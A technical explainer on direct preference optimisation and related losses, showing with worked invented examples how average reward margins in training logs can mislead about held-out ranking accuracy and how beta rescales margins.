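# Why preference-optimisation training can show large reward margins alongside poor held-out accuracy

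## What preference optimisation trains and what its logs report

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The training log records the gap between the model's scores for the two answers (the reward margin) and how often the model scores the better one higher (the accuracy). The margin can grow throughout a run while the model ranks pairs outside the training set no better than chance.

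Developers usually train a model on comparisons between answers only after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the version of preference optimisation known as DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They explain that comparisons are practical because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Their dialogue experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant. Each conversation ends with two alternative replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

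### From pairs of answers to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. It records one judge's verdict, and another judge might have preferred the other answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference as the probability that a randomly picked person favours one answer over the other. For each pair, the dataset holds only a single draw from that probability, a 1 or a 0. Even a model that matched the true preferences exactly would therefore rank some pairs differently from their labels.

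To turn verdicts into scores, DPO and the older methods it builds on generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a judge picks the chosen answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this.

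The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ). Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from where it began. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that the model in training generates. It is the usual measure of drift because it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily training penalises drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for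 the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

DPO removes the reinforcement learning by algebra, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out every step. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Next comes a normalising constant for each prompt, a sum over every possible answer:

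Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns the expression into a KL divergence between π and a new distribution, minus a term that training cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is that new distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and rescales them so that they sum to one. Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could do little with it directly, because estimating Z(x) means summing over all the texts a language model could write. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

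r(x, y) = β × log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Write s(y) for the log-ratio log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), now with the model in training in place of the optimal one. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded verdict:

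L_DPO = −log σ( β × s(y_c) − β × s(y_r) )

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation in the same form.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some function of the form β × s(y) predicts the same preferences. The two functions may differ by an amount that depends on the prompt, so only comparisons within a pair are informative. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean the first answer is better. The proof describes an ideal model given the true rewards, and it does not guarantee how a network trained on a finite set of pairs will score a pair it was not trained on.

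### Margin, accuracy and one worked pair

The quantity β × s(y) is the implicit reward of an answer. A positive value means that training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative value means less probable. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that the model reads and writes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measures follow directly:

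log-ratio gap: d = s(y_c) − s(y_r)

reward margin: m = β × d

reward accuracy: the share of pairs with m > 0

Suppose the two models give one pair these log-probabilities, in nats:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Trained model | −58 | −56 |
| Change, s(y) | +2 | −6 |

The log-ratio gap is 2 − (−6) = 8 nats. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.6, and the reward margin is 0.8. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, and a dataset containing only this pair would have a reward accuracy of 100%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded verdict a probability of 69%, so the loss is 0.37. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

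The trained model in this example still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−56) than the chosen one (−58). The pair would therefore fail on ranking accuracy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses this measure, which compares the trained model's own probabilities without the reference model.

A developer can compute margin and accuracy on the training pairs or on held-out pairs, which are used only for measurement. Scores unrelated to the labels would give a reward accuracy of about 50% on held-out pairs.

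Drift needs a separate measurement because the margin is computed on answers in the dataset, while the KL divergence is computed on answers the trained model writes. In an experiment on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Rafailov and colleagues had each model answer a set of test prompts after every 100 training steps, and summed the KL divergence token by token over each answer. Across 22 runs of several training methods, they plotted the reward each method achieved against its drift. On summarisation and dialogue, where no true reward function was available, they reported win rates, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a fixed baseline answer. In summarisation, DPO reached a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These results show that DPO can improve a model's answers, but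 they do not measure how well its implicit reward ranks the answers in pairs it has not seen.

### Three related losses

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward in the objective with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed comparison model, and keeps a KL penalty with weight τ (tau). At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between two answers equals the difference between their probabilities of winning, divided by τ.

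A dataset contains verdicts and not probabilities, so the loss has to use the verdict. Taken in its recorded order, a pair has a target of 1/τ; taken in reverse order, its target is 0. The two squared errors add up to (d − 1/τ)² + (−d)², which equals 2 × (d − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. Dropping the constant and the factor of 2 leaves the loss that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states for a dataset of pairs:

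L_IPO = ( d − 1/(2τ) )²

The loss is lowest when the gap equals a fixed target margin, 1/(2τ). When τ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The worked pair above has a gap of 8 nats, which exceeds the target by 3 and gives a loss of 9.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dispensed with pairs altogether. Their method takes single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. Its name, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point is a baseline z0, and the loss for one answer is

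desirable: λ_D × ( 1 − σ( β × (s(y) − z0) ) )

undesirable: λ_U × ( 1 − σ( β × (z0 − s(y)) ) )

In theory, z0 is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Generating answers to estimate it would be slow, so the implementation matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased and use it because it takes little compute. The weights λ_D and λ_U balance desirable and undesirable answers. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D somewhere between 10 and 15. The loss contains no margin between two answers, but a developer with paired data can still compute one from the scores.

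SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, does without the reference model. A model generates text from its own probabilities alone, and Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match that. They also divide by length, since a longer answer tends to have a lower total log-probability simply because it has more tokens. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

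L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) × log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) × log π(y_r|x) − γ )

where γ (gamma) is again a target margin. Meng and colleagues report good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the β of SimPO is some twenty times the 0.1 of the DPO example above. The table leaves out the prompt x for brevity.

| Method | Score of an answer y | Reference model | Divides by length | Hyperparameters |
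|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | Yes | No | β |
| IPO | log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | Yes | No | τ, which sets the target 1/(2τ) |
| KTO | β × ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − z0 ) | Yes | No | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| SimPO | (β / length) × log π(y) | No | Yes | β, γ |

DPO and SimPO scores are on different scales. If the chosen answer in the worked pair had 40 tokens and the rejected one 25, the trained model's log-probabilities per token would be −1.45 and −2.24. SimPO with β at 2 would then give a margin of 1.58, while DPO gives 0.8 for the same model and answers. A larger margin under one method than under another is therefore not evidence of better training.

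### What the training log contains

Many developers run these methods with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. Its documentation, *DPO Trainer*, lists four reward metrics. "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected" are the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. "rewards/margins" is the average of m over pairs, already multiplied by β, and "rewards/accuracies" is the proportion of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The logged accuracy is therefore reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy, which is not listed. The list also omits the KL divergence, so a developer who wants to know about drift has to measure it separately.

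The library records these metrics in both training and evaluation, but evaluation is off by default. To get held-out figures, a developer has to supply a second dataset and change the setting that schedules evaluation. The quick-start example in the documentation supplies only the training split of a public dataset and leaves that setting unchanged, so anyone who copies it will see margins and accuracies only for training batches.

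During the first pass through the data, training-batch accuracy gives some indication of how the model performs on new pairs, because the trainer scores each batch before updating the model on it. But TRL makes three passes by default. From the second pass onwards, the model has already trained on every pair it scores, so high accuracy may reflect memory of those pairs.

The readings are also noisy. The default settings log every 10 steps and process 8 pairs per step on each device, so each entry covers 80 pairs on a single GPU. An accuracy computed over 80 independent pairs has a standard error of more than five percentage points when the true value is near 50%, so a single reading of 58% is weak evidence that the true accuracy is above 50%.

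The logged rewards can confuse new users. One user asked on Hugging Face's forum what a plot of DPO metrics showed, since the chosen reward had risen to 15 and the rejected reward had fallen to −35, so the values could not be probabilities. If both values came from the same point in the run, the average margin was 50. At TRL's default β of 0.1, that would be a log-ratio gap of 500 nats.

Even the units of a logged margin need checking. The company Thinking Machines documents its own DPO trainer with a sample log and describes the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards. In the sample, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of about 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. The larger figure is consistent with the logged loss of 0.684, whereas an average margin of 0.0021 could not produce an average loss below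 0.692. The software may have multiplied by a β of 0.1 twice. In TRL, the uncertainty concerns the IPO loss. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* described this loss as averaging log-likelihoods over an answer, where the DPO loss sums them. The IPO formula above contains no such average. With averaging, a target of 5 would mean 5 nats per token, which is a far larger gap than 5 nats in total for all but very short answers.

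That earlier version also told users, "An increasing trend in the reward margin indicates that the model is improving". The quick-start section of the current version no longer includes this sentence. Under the default settings, following the advice meant treating a higher average m on training pairs as a sign of better answers to other prompts. The DPO loss directly rewards a rising average, so the rise shows that the optimiser is working. It does not show whether m is above zero on held-out pairs, which the default log does not record.

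## Why a large average margin can go with low accuracy

A developer who finds a large average margin on held-out pairs might reason like this:

1. The average reward margin on held-out pairs is large and positive.
2. If the average margin is large and positive, most pairs have a positive margin.
3. If most held-out pairs have a positive margin, the model has learned the preferences in the data.
4. Therefore the model has learned the preferences in the data.

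A large average margin does not imply that most margins are positive, because a few large positive margins can outweigh many small negative ones. If one pair has a margin of +100 and ninety-nine have margins of −1, the average is positive, but reward accuracy, which counts only the signs, is 1%. A positive average guarantees only that at least one pair has a positive margin. Accuracy is the right quantity to start from when judging whether a model has learned the preferences, although mislabelled pairs distort it.

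### One hundred invented pairs

Suppose that 48 of 100 held-out pairs have a margin of +10 and the other 52 have a margin of −2. The average margin is (480 − 104) / 100 = 3.76, but the accuracy is 48%. The DPO loss doesn't cap the large margins. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal Preference Optimization* that the difference between the two implicit rewards can grow without bound if the model moves away from the reference.

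The model gives the recorded verdict a probability above 99.99% on 48 pairs and 12% on the other 52. Putting the average margin of 3.76 into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 98%, but no pair in the set has a margin near 3.76.

The average DPO loss over the 100 pairs is 1.11, which is worse than the 0.69 (ln 2) of an untrained model, even though the average margin is large. A pair with a margin of +10 has a loss of about 0.00005, and a pair with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13. Large positive margins can offset negative ones in the average margin but not in the average loss, because the loss falls only slightly as a positive margin grows and rises steeply as a negative margin becomes more negative. Raising a margin from 2 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.13, whereas lowering a margin from −2 to −10 raises it by 7.87.

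A developer who has only the average margin and the average loss can still detect wide variation between pairs by comparing the two. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin. If all 100 pairs had a margin of 3.76, the average loss would be 0.023. The actual average is 48 times that, which is possible only if the margins vary a great deal.

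### What the loss and the variance can establish

The loss also puts a ceiling on the share of wrong pairs. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least ln 2, and no pair has a negative loss. If a share w of the pairs is wrong, the average loss is therefore at least w × ln 2, which rearranges to

w ≤ average loss / ln 2

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.11 / 0.69 = 1.6. A share can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. It becomes informative only when the loss is below 0.69, and it guarantees that most pairs are right only when the loss is below 0.35. The same argument works for other losses if the divisor is changed to the minimum loss on a wrong pair. For SimPO, that minimum is log(1 + e^γ), or 1.31 when the target margin γ is 1. For IPO, it is the square of the target margin.

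If the variance of the margins is available too, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a second ceiling. For an average margin μ above zero and a variance v,

w ≤ v / (v + μ²)

The margins in the example have a variance of 35.9, so their standard deviation is 6.0. The upper bound on the share of wrongly ranked pairs is 35.9 / (35.9 + 14.1), or 72%, which is well above the true share of 52%. The bound guarantees that most pairs are right only if the standard deviation is smaller than the average, and it guarantees 90% accuracy only if the average is at least three times the standard deviation. No sharper bound is possible from the average and variance alone, because a set with 72% of its margins at exactly zero and the rest at about 13.3 would have the same average and variance.

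A stronger conclusion needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and that assumption can be wrong. If the margins in the example were normally distributed with the same average and standard deviation, about 73% of pairs would have a positive margin, but the true figure is 48%. Computing a variance requires the individual margins, and a developer who has those can count how many are positive. The bounds are therefore mainly useful for reading other people's results, where the individual margins are often missing.

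### Small margins with high accuracy

The error runs in the other direction as well. Here are three invented sets of 100 pairs:

| Margins | Average | Median | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 at +10, 52 at −2 | 3.76 | −2 | 48% | 1.11 |
| All at +3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 90 at +0.1, 10 at −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.65 |

The model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly in the set with the smallest average margin. Its loss there is only just below that of an untrained model, because all the margins are small. The loss bound is too loose to be useful here, since it allows up to 94% of the pairs to be ranked wrongly, whereas Cantelli's inequality allows at most 36%.

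A milder case appears in the published evaluation log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a chat model fine-tuned with one pass of DPO. After 100 steps, the average margin was 0.033 and the accuracy was already 69.9%. By the end of the run, the margin had grown about twentyfold to 0.664, while the accuracy had risen only to 74.2%.

Hugging Face trained *zephyr-7b-beta*, a related model from 2023, for three passes through a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. At step 400 its evaluation margin was 1.51, with an accuracy of 79.7% and a loss of 0.496. By the end of training the margin had grown to 3.80, but the accuracy was 78.1% and the loss had risen to 0.750. A developer who went by the margin alone would have chosen the final model over the one from step 400, even though the final model ranked the evaluation pairs no better.

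That final loss is above ln 2, the loss of an untrained model, even though more than three quarters of the pairs were right. A minority of wrong pairs with margins far below zero can raise the held-out loss this much, so a loss above ln 2 doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy is at chance. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes bad answers. Hugging Face reported that at release this was the highest-ranked chat model of its size on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of generated answers.

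### The spread of held-out margins in a study of ties

Few publications report the standard deviation of reward margins on unseen pairs, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does. Chen and colleagues had a translation model produce 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst versions of a sentence formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the higher-scoring version counted as the winner. They trained models with DPO, either on clear pairs only or on both kinds, and computed reward margins on 3,980 held-out pairs of each kind. The table gives the average margin, with the standard deviation in brackets.

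| Training pairs | Beta | Held-out clear pairs | Held-out tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 0.1 | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Clear only | 0.5 | 9.5 (13.2) | 0.6 (9.4) |
| Clear only | 1.0 | 10.0 (11.1) | 0.4 (7.9) |
| Clear and tied | 0.1 | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Clear and tied | 0.5 | 2.3 (3.2) | 0.3 (3.2) |
| Clear and tied | 1.0 | 2.5 (3.3) | 0.2 (2.7) |

For the models trained on clear pairs only, the standard deviation of the margin on clear pairs is around 12, which is larger than the average margin at every beta. Cantelli's inequality therefore allows up to 55% to 68% of the pairs to be ranked wrongly, depending on beta. The models nevertheless did well. At a beta of 0.1, a plot of the preference probabilities shows that the DPO model favoured the better translation on most clear pairs. The average and standard deviation alone could not have established this.

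The tied pairs show that a small average margin can also be misleading. Ideally, the model should be close to indifferent between two translations of nearly equal quality, but Chen and colleagues found that it gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or close to 1. The margins had standard deviations of roughly 8 to 13, but averaged only 0.7 because large positive and negative values cancelled out.

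Adding tied pairs to the training data cut the average margin on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4 at a beta of 0.1. The standard deviation shrank as well, and the ratio of average to standard deviation rose from 0.68 to 0.73. At a beta of 1.0 the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.76, though far less steeply than the average. Training ordinary DPO on the ties did lower translation quality at most levels of drift, but the drop in average margin is a poor guide to how much worse the model had become at telling good translations from bad.

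The averages are also sensitive to a few extreme pairs. *Less is More* (2025) plots implicit reward margins on three public preference datasets and finds that they cluster around zero. Small changes to the model can flip the sign of a margin near zero, which changes the accuracy but hardly moves the average. A few very large margins can raise the average while hardly changing the accuracy. *ξ-DPO* (2026) measures reward gaps under the model before training and finds that the largest lie far above the 99th percentile. It therefore sets its target margin from a quantile, because a target based on the maximum would be too demanding for ordinary pairs.

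### Long answers and extreme tokens

Part of the variation comes from differences in answer length. DPO scores an answer by the log-ratio s(y), which is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger total in a longer answer.

Suppose a held-out set has ten pairs. In nine of them, both answers have 30 tokens, and training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.1 nats per token while leaving the rejected answer's unchanged, so each pair has a log-ratio gap of −3 nats. In the tenth pair, both answers have 1,000 tokens, and training has lowered only the rejected answer's log-probability, also by 0.1 nats per token, so the gap is +100 nats. With beta at 0.1, each short pair has a margin of −0.3 and the long pair has a margin of +10. The average margin is therefore 0.73, but the accuracy is 10%. The long pair outweighs the nine short ones because of its length,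 and an average of the per-token gaps would be negative.

Differences in length within a pair cause a separate problem. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen answer that is much longer than the rejected one, and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. But the direction of the bias depends on whether training has raised or lowered the answers' probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both have lost 0.1 nats per token. Their log-ratios are −10 and −20, so the shorter answer gains a 10-nat advantage even though the log-probability per token has fallen equally for both.

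Developers can stop the reward from scaling with answer length by averaging over tokens instead of summing, as SimPO does. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, applies this average to the DPO reward with a beta of 5 and, unlike SimPO, keeps the reference model. The per-token margins still vary in size between pairs, so their average can be positive even when accuracy is low.

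A few tokens can also dominate the sum. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared models before and after DPO token by token. Most tokens' probabilities changed little, but a few changed a lot, especially when beta was small and so held the model only weakly to the reference. Some had a log-probability difference of −10, meaning training had made them about 22,000 times less likely. One such token in a rejected answer adds 10 nats to the log-ratio gap, which adds 1 to the margin when beta is 0.1.

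### How many held-out pairs are enough

Even when the signs of the margins are counted correctly, the measured accuracy is only an estimate. With n independent pairs and a true accuracy p, its standard error is √( p(1 − p)/n ), which is 5 percentage points for 100 pairs when p is near 50%. The 48% in the invented example is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 38% to 58%. A developer needs 400 pairs for a true accuracy of 55% to be two standard errors above chance, and 2,500 pairs for 52%. Pairs that share a prompt give less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

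The average margin can look far more certain than the accuracy on the same data. In the example, the standard error is 6.0 / √100, or 0.6, so the average of 3.76 is more than six standard errors above zero. A significance test would give strong evidence that the average is positive, but it would not test whether the model ranks pairs better than chance.

Many evaluation sets are small. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) had 98 held-out pairs, but the validation margin logged during training came from a fixed subset of 20, 15 on style and 5 on using software tools. With 20 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the margins in this subset varied as much as those on the clear translation pairs, the standard error of their average would be about 2.7.

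The accuracies in the log of *zephyr-7b-beta* are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each may have been calculated from as few as 64 pairs. In that case, the fall from 79.7% to 78.1% would be a net loss of one pair. The accuracies for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* are multiples of 1/256, so if each was calculated from 256 pairs, the rise from 69.9% to 74.2% would be a net gain of 11 pairs.

When a developer compares two versions of a model on the same pairs, the difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs that one version ranks correctly and the other doesn't. If there are 20 such pairs out of 100, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points when neither version is truly better. Scoring each version on a separate set of 100 pairs would give a standard error of about 7 points when both accuracies are near 50%.

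### Statistics to report beside the average

The most direct remedy is to report the share of pairs with a margin of zero or below, together with the number of pairs. The median also helps because it is negative whenever more than half the margins are. In the example of 100 pairs, the median of −2 would have shown immediately that at least half the margins were negative.

The 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles describe the rest of the distribution, and together they are enough to distinguish a set of uniformly modest margins from one with a few enormous values. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, plots the score distributions of 42 models with their medians and quartiles. The DPO models' scores there are all large negative numbers because they are sums of log-probabilities, which is another reason not to compare raw averages between models. TRL logs only averages, so a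 developer who wants percentiles has to save the margin of every held-out pair.

The report should also include the average held-out loss, with ln 2 beside it for comparison. Confident errors raise this loss more than narrow ones do, while the share of wrong pairs counts both equally.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it gives a near-tie the same weight as an obvious preference. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this on a dataset where language-model judges had scored every answer. The difference between two answers' scores indicated how strong the preference was. They trained models on pairs of preferences, with the stronger preference in each pair labelled. Giving every preference equal representation produced the highest held-out accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. Drawing the pairs at random, which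 made strong preferences appear more often, produced lower accuracy but margins that tracked the score differences more closely. The model with the highest overall accuracy had become more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones. Where a dataset includes such scores, plotting accuracy against preference strength, as Chittepu and colleagues did, can show which pairs a model gets wrong.

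## How beta changes the size of the margin

The reward margin is beta times the log-ratio gap, so its size depends partly on a value the developer chose before training. Beta converts the gap from nats into units of reward, determines how wide the gap would be in an ideally trained model, and scales the gradient that widens the gap during training. A developer who confuses these roles can attribute a larger margin to learning when only the units have changed.

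### Beta as a unit of measurement

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes beta as a coefficient that "maps policy log ratios to implicit reward units". The worked pair with a gap of 8 nats has a margin of 0.8 at a beta of 0.1. Rescoring the same model with a beta of 0.5 would raise the margin to 4 without changing any of the model's probabilities. Beta is always positive, so multiplying by it can't change the sign of a margin, and reward accuracy stays the same.

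The average loss does change. Suppose the 100 invented pairs with margins of +10 and −2 came from a model scored with a beta of 0.1, so that their gaps are +100 and −20 nats. Rescoring them gives:

| Beta used for scoring | Average margin | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 48% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 3.76 | 48% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 48% | 10.4 |

The loss is below an untrained model's loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) when beta is 0.01, and above it when beta is 0.1. Whether a loss is below ln 2 therefore depends on beta as well as on the model. The ratio of the average margin to its standard deviation doesn't depend on beta, so Cantelli's inequality gives the same bound in all three rows.

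*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives an example of the loss ranking real runs in the wrong order. The run with a beta of 0.015 had the lowest DPO loss on validation pairs, even though it had learned less than runs with smaller betas. When the runs were scored on a common scale, it had the highest loss. A developer comparing runs should therefore either divide each margin by its beta, which recovers the gap in nats, or compute every loss with one fixed beta.

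### The margin of an ideal model

Suppose that a share p of all raters prefers the chosen answer. Averaged over the raters, the DPO loss on the pair is

−p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−m)

The slope of this expression with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that σ(m) = p, or

m = log( p / (1 − p) )

The best margin, m, is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the chosen answer, so it depends only on the raters, not on beta. Beta matters when we convert the margin back into a gap in nats, d = m/β.

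| Share preferring the chosen answer | Best margin | Gap at beta 0.1 (nats) | Gap at beta 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | −4.1 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.2 |

If 75% of raters prefer the chosen answer, an ideal model has a margin of 1.10 whether beta is 0.1 or 0.5. With a beta of 0.5, it reaches that margin after moving a fifth as far from the reference model as it would with a beta of 0.1. In the first row, the recorded preference was the minority's, so the ideal margin is negative.

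The formula also shows whether a margin is plausible. An average margin of 50, as in the forum user's plot, would be right only if fewer than one rater in 10²¹ disagreed with a typical label, so margins of that size can't be estimates of how often people disagree. They are possible because a dataset with one verdict per pair records p as 1, and the formula gives no finite margin for that value.

Kruzhilov adds that DPO's beta combines two quantities even in theory. It equals λ/s, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective and s is the scale of the noise in raters' verdicts, which the usual derivation fixes at 1. Doubling both λ and s leaves the loss unchanged, so preference data alone isn't enough to tell whether a large beta reflects a heavy penalty or consistent raters.

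### How beta scales the gradient

A real training run moves towards the best margin in small steps, and beta affects the size of those steps. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the gap has the magnitude

pull = β × σ(−β × d)

The loss falls at a rate of βσ(−βd) per nat of gap, where d is the gap. A larger β increases the first factor, but it also makes the second factor, σ(−βd), shrink faster as the gap widens.

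| Gap (nats) | Pull at beta 0.1 | Pull at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the start of training, when the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios is zero for every pair, the DPO loss has a gradient with respect to that gap that is five times as large with a beta of 0.5 as with a beta of 0.1. The two gradients are equal at a gap of about 5 nats, and at 20 nats the gradient is about 500 times as large with the smaller beta.

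Kruzhilov checked the prediction for the first step by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter language model, on the preference dataset HelpSteer3. He used plain stochastic gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the parameters. Across betas from 0.0005 to 0.01, the size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%.

A simplified calculation illustrates what happens over a longer run. Suppose that each step widens the gap of a single pair by exactly the pull:

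| Steps | Gap at beta 0.1 | Gap at beta 0.5 | Margin at beta 0.1 | Margin at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 0.79 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 29.0 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

After 10 steps, the model with the larger beta has moved about four times as far as the other. After 2,000 steps, it has moved less than half as far, yet its margin is still more than twice as large, so a developer who judged drift by the logged margin would wrongly conclude that it had moved further.

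Two common descriptions of beta seem to conflict, but they fit different stages of training. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) discusses β-DPO, a method that raises beta for batches with large average margins, and calls the higher beta "more conservative". Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, write that a larger beta can cause "overly aggressive updates". The first description fits the end of a long run, because with a large beta the gradient nearly vanishes at a narrower gap. The second fits the early steps under plain gradient descent, when a large beta makes each update bigger. Which description matters in practice depends on when training stops.

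Kruzhilov turns this into a formula by supposing that training on a pair effectively ends once the pull falls below some tolerance t. The tolerance stands in for several limits at once, including noise in the gradients, a falling learning rate and the end of the run. Setting the pull equal to t and solving gives

d = (1/β) × log( β/t − 1 ), provided that β is greater than 2t

If beta is 2t or less, the pull is too weak even at the first step, and the model stays where it began. The widest gap occurs when beta is about 4.6t, and beyond that point the gap narrows as beta grows. With a tolerance of 0.0006, close to the value that Kruzhilov fitted to the HelpSteer3 runs, the formula gives:

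| Beta | Final gap (nats) | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.11 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 6.72 |

As predicted, the measured drift rose and then fell as beta increased. With very small betas, the KL divergence barely changed during training. It reached 0.83 nats per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. A larger beta therefore reduces drift only above the peak, and the usual value of 0.1 is well above it in these runs. A lower learning rate or a shorter run would raise the tolerance and move the peak towards larger betas.

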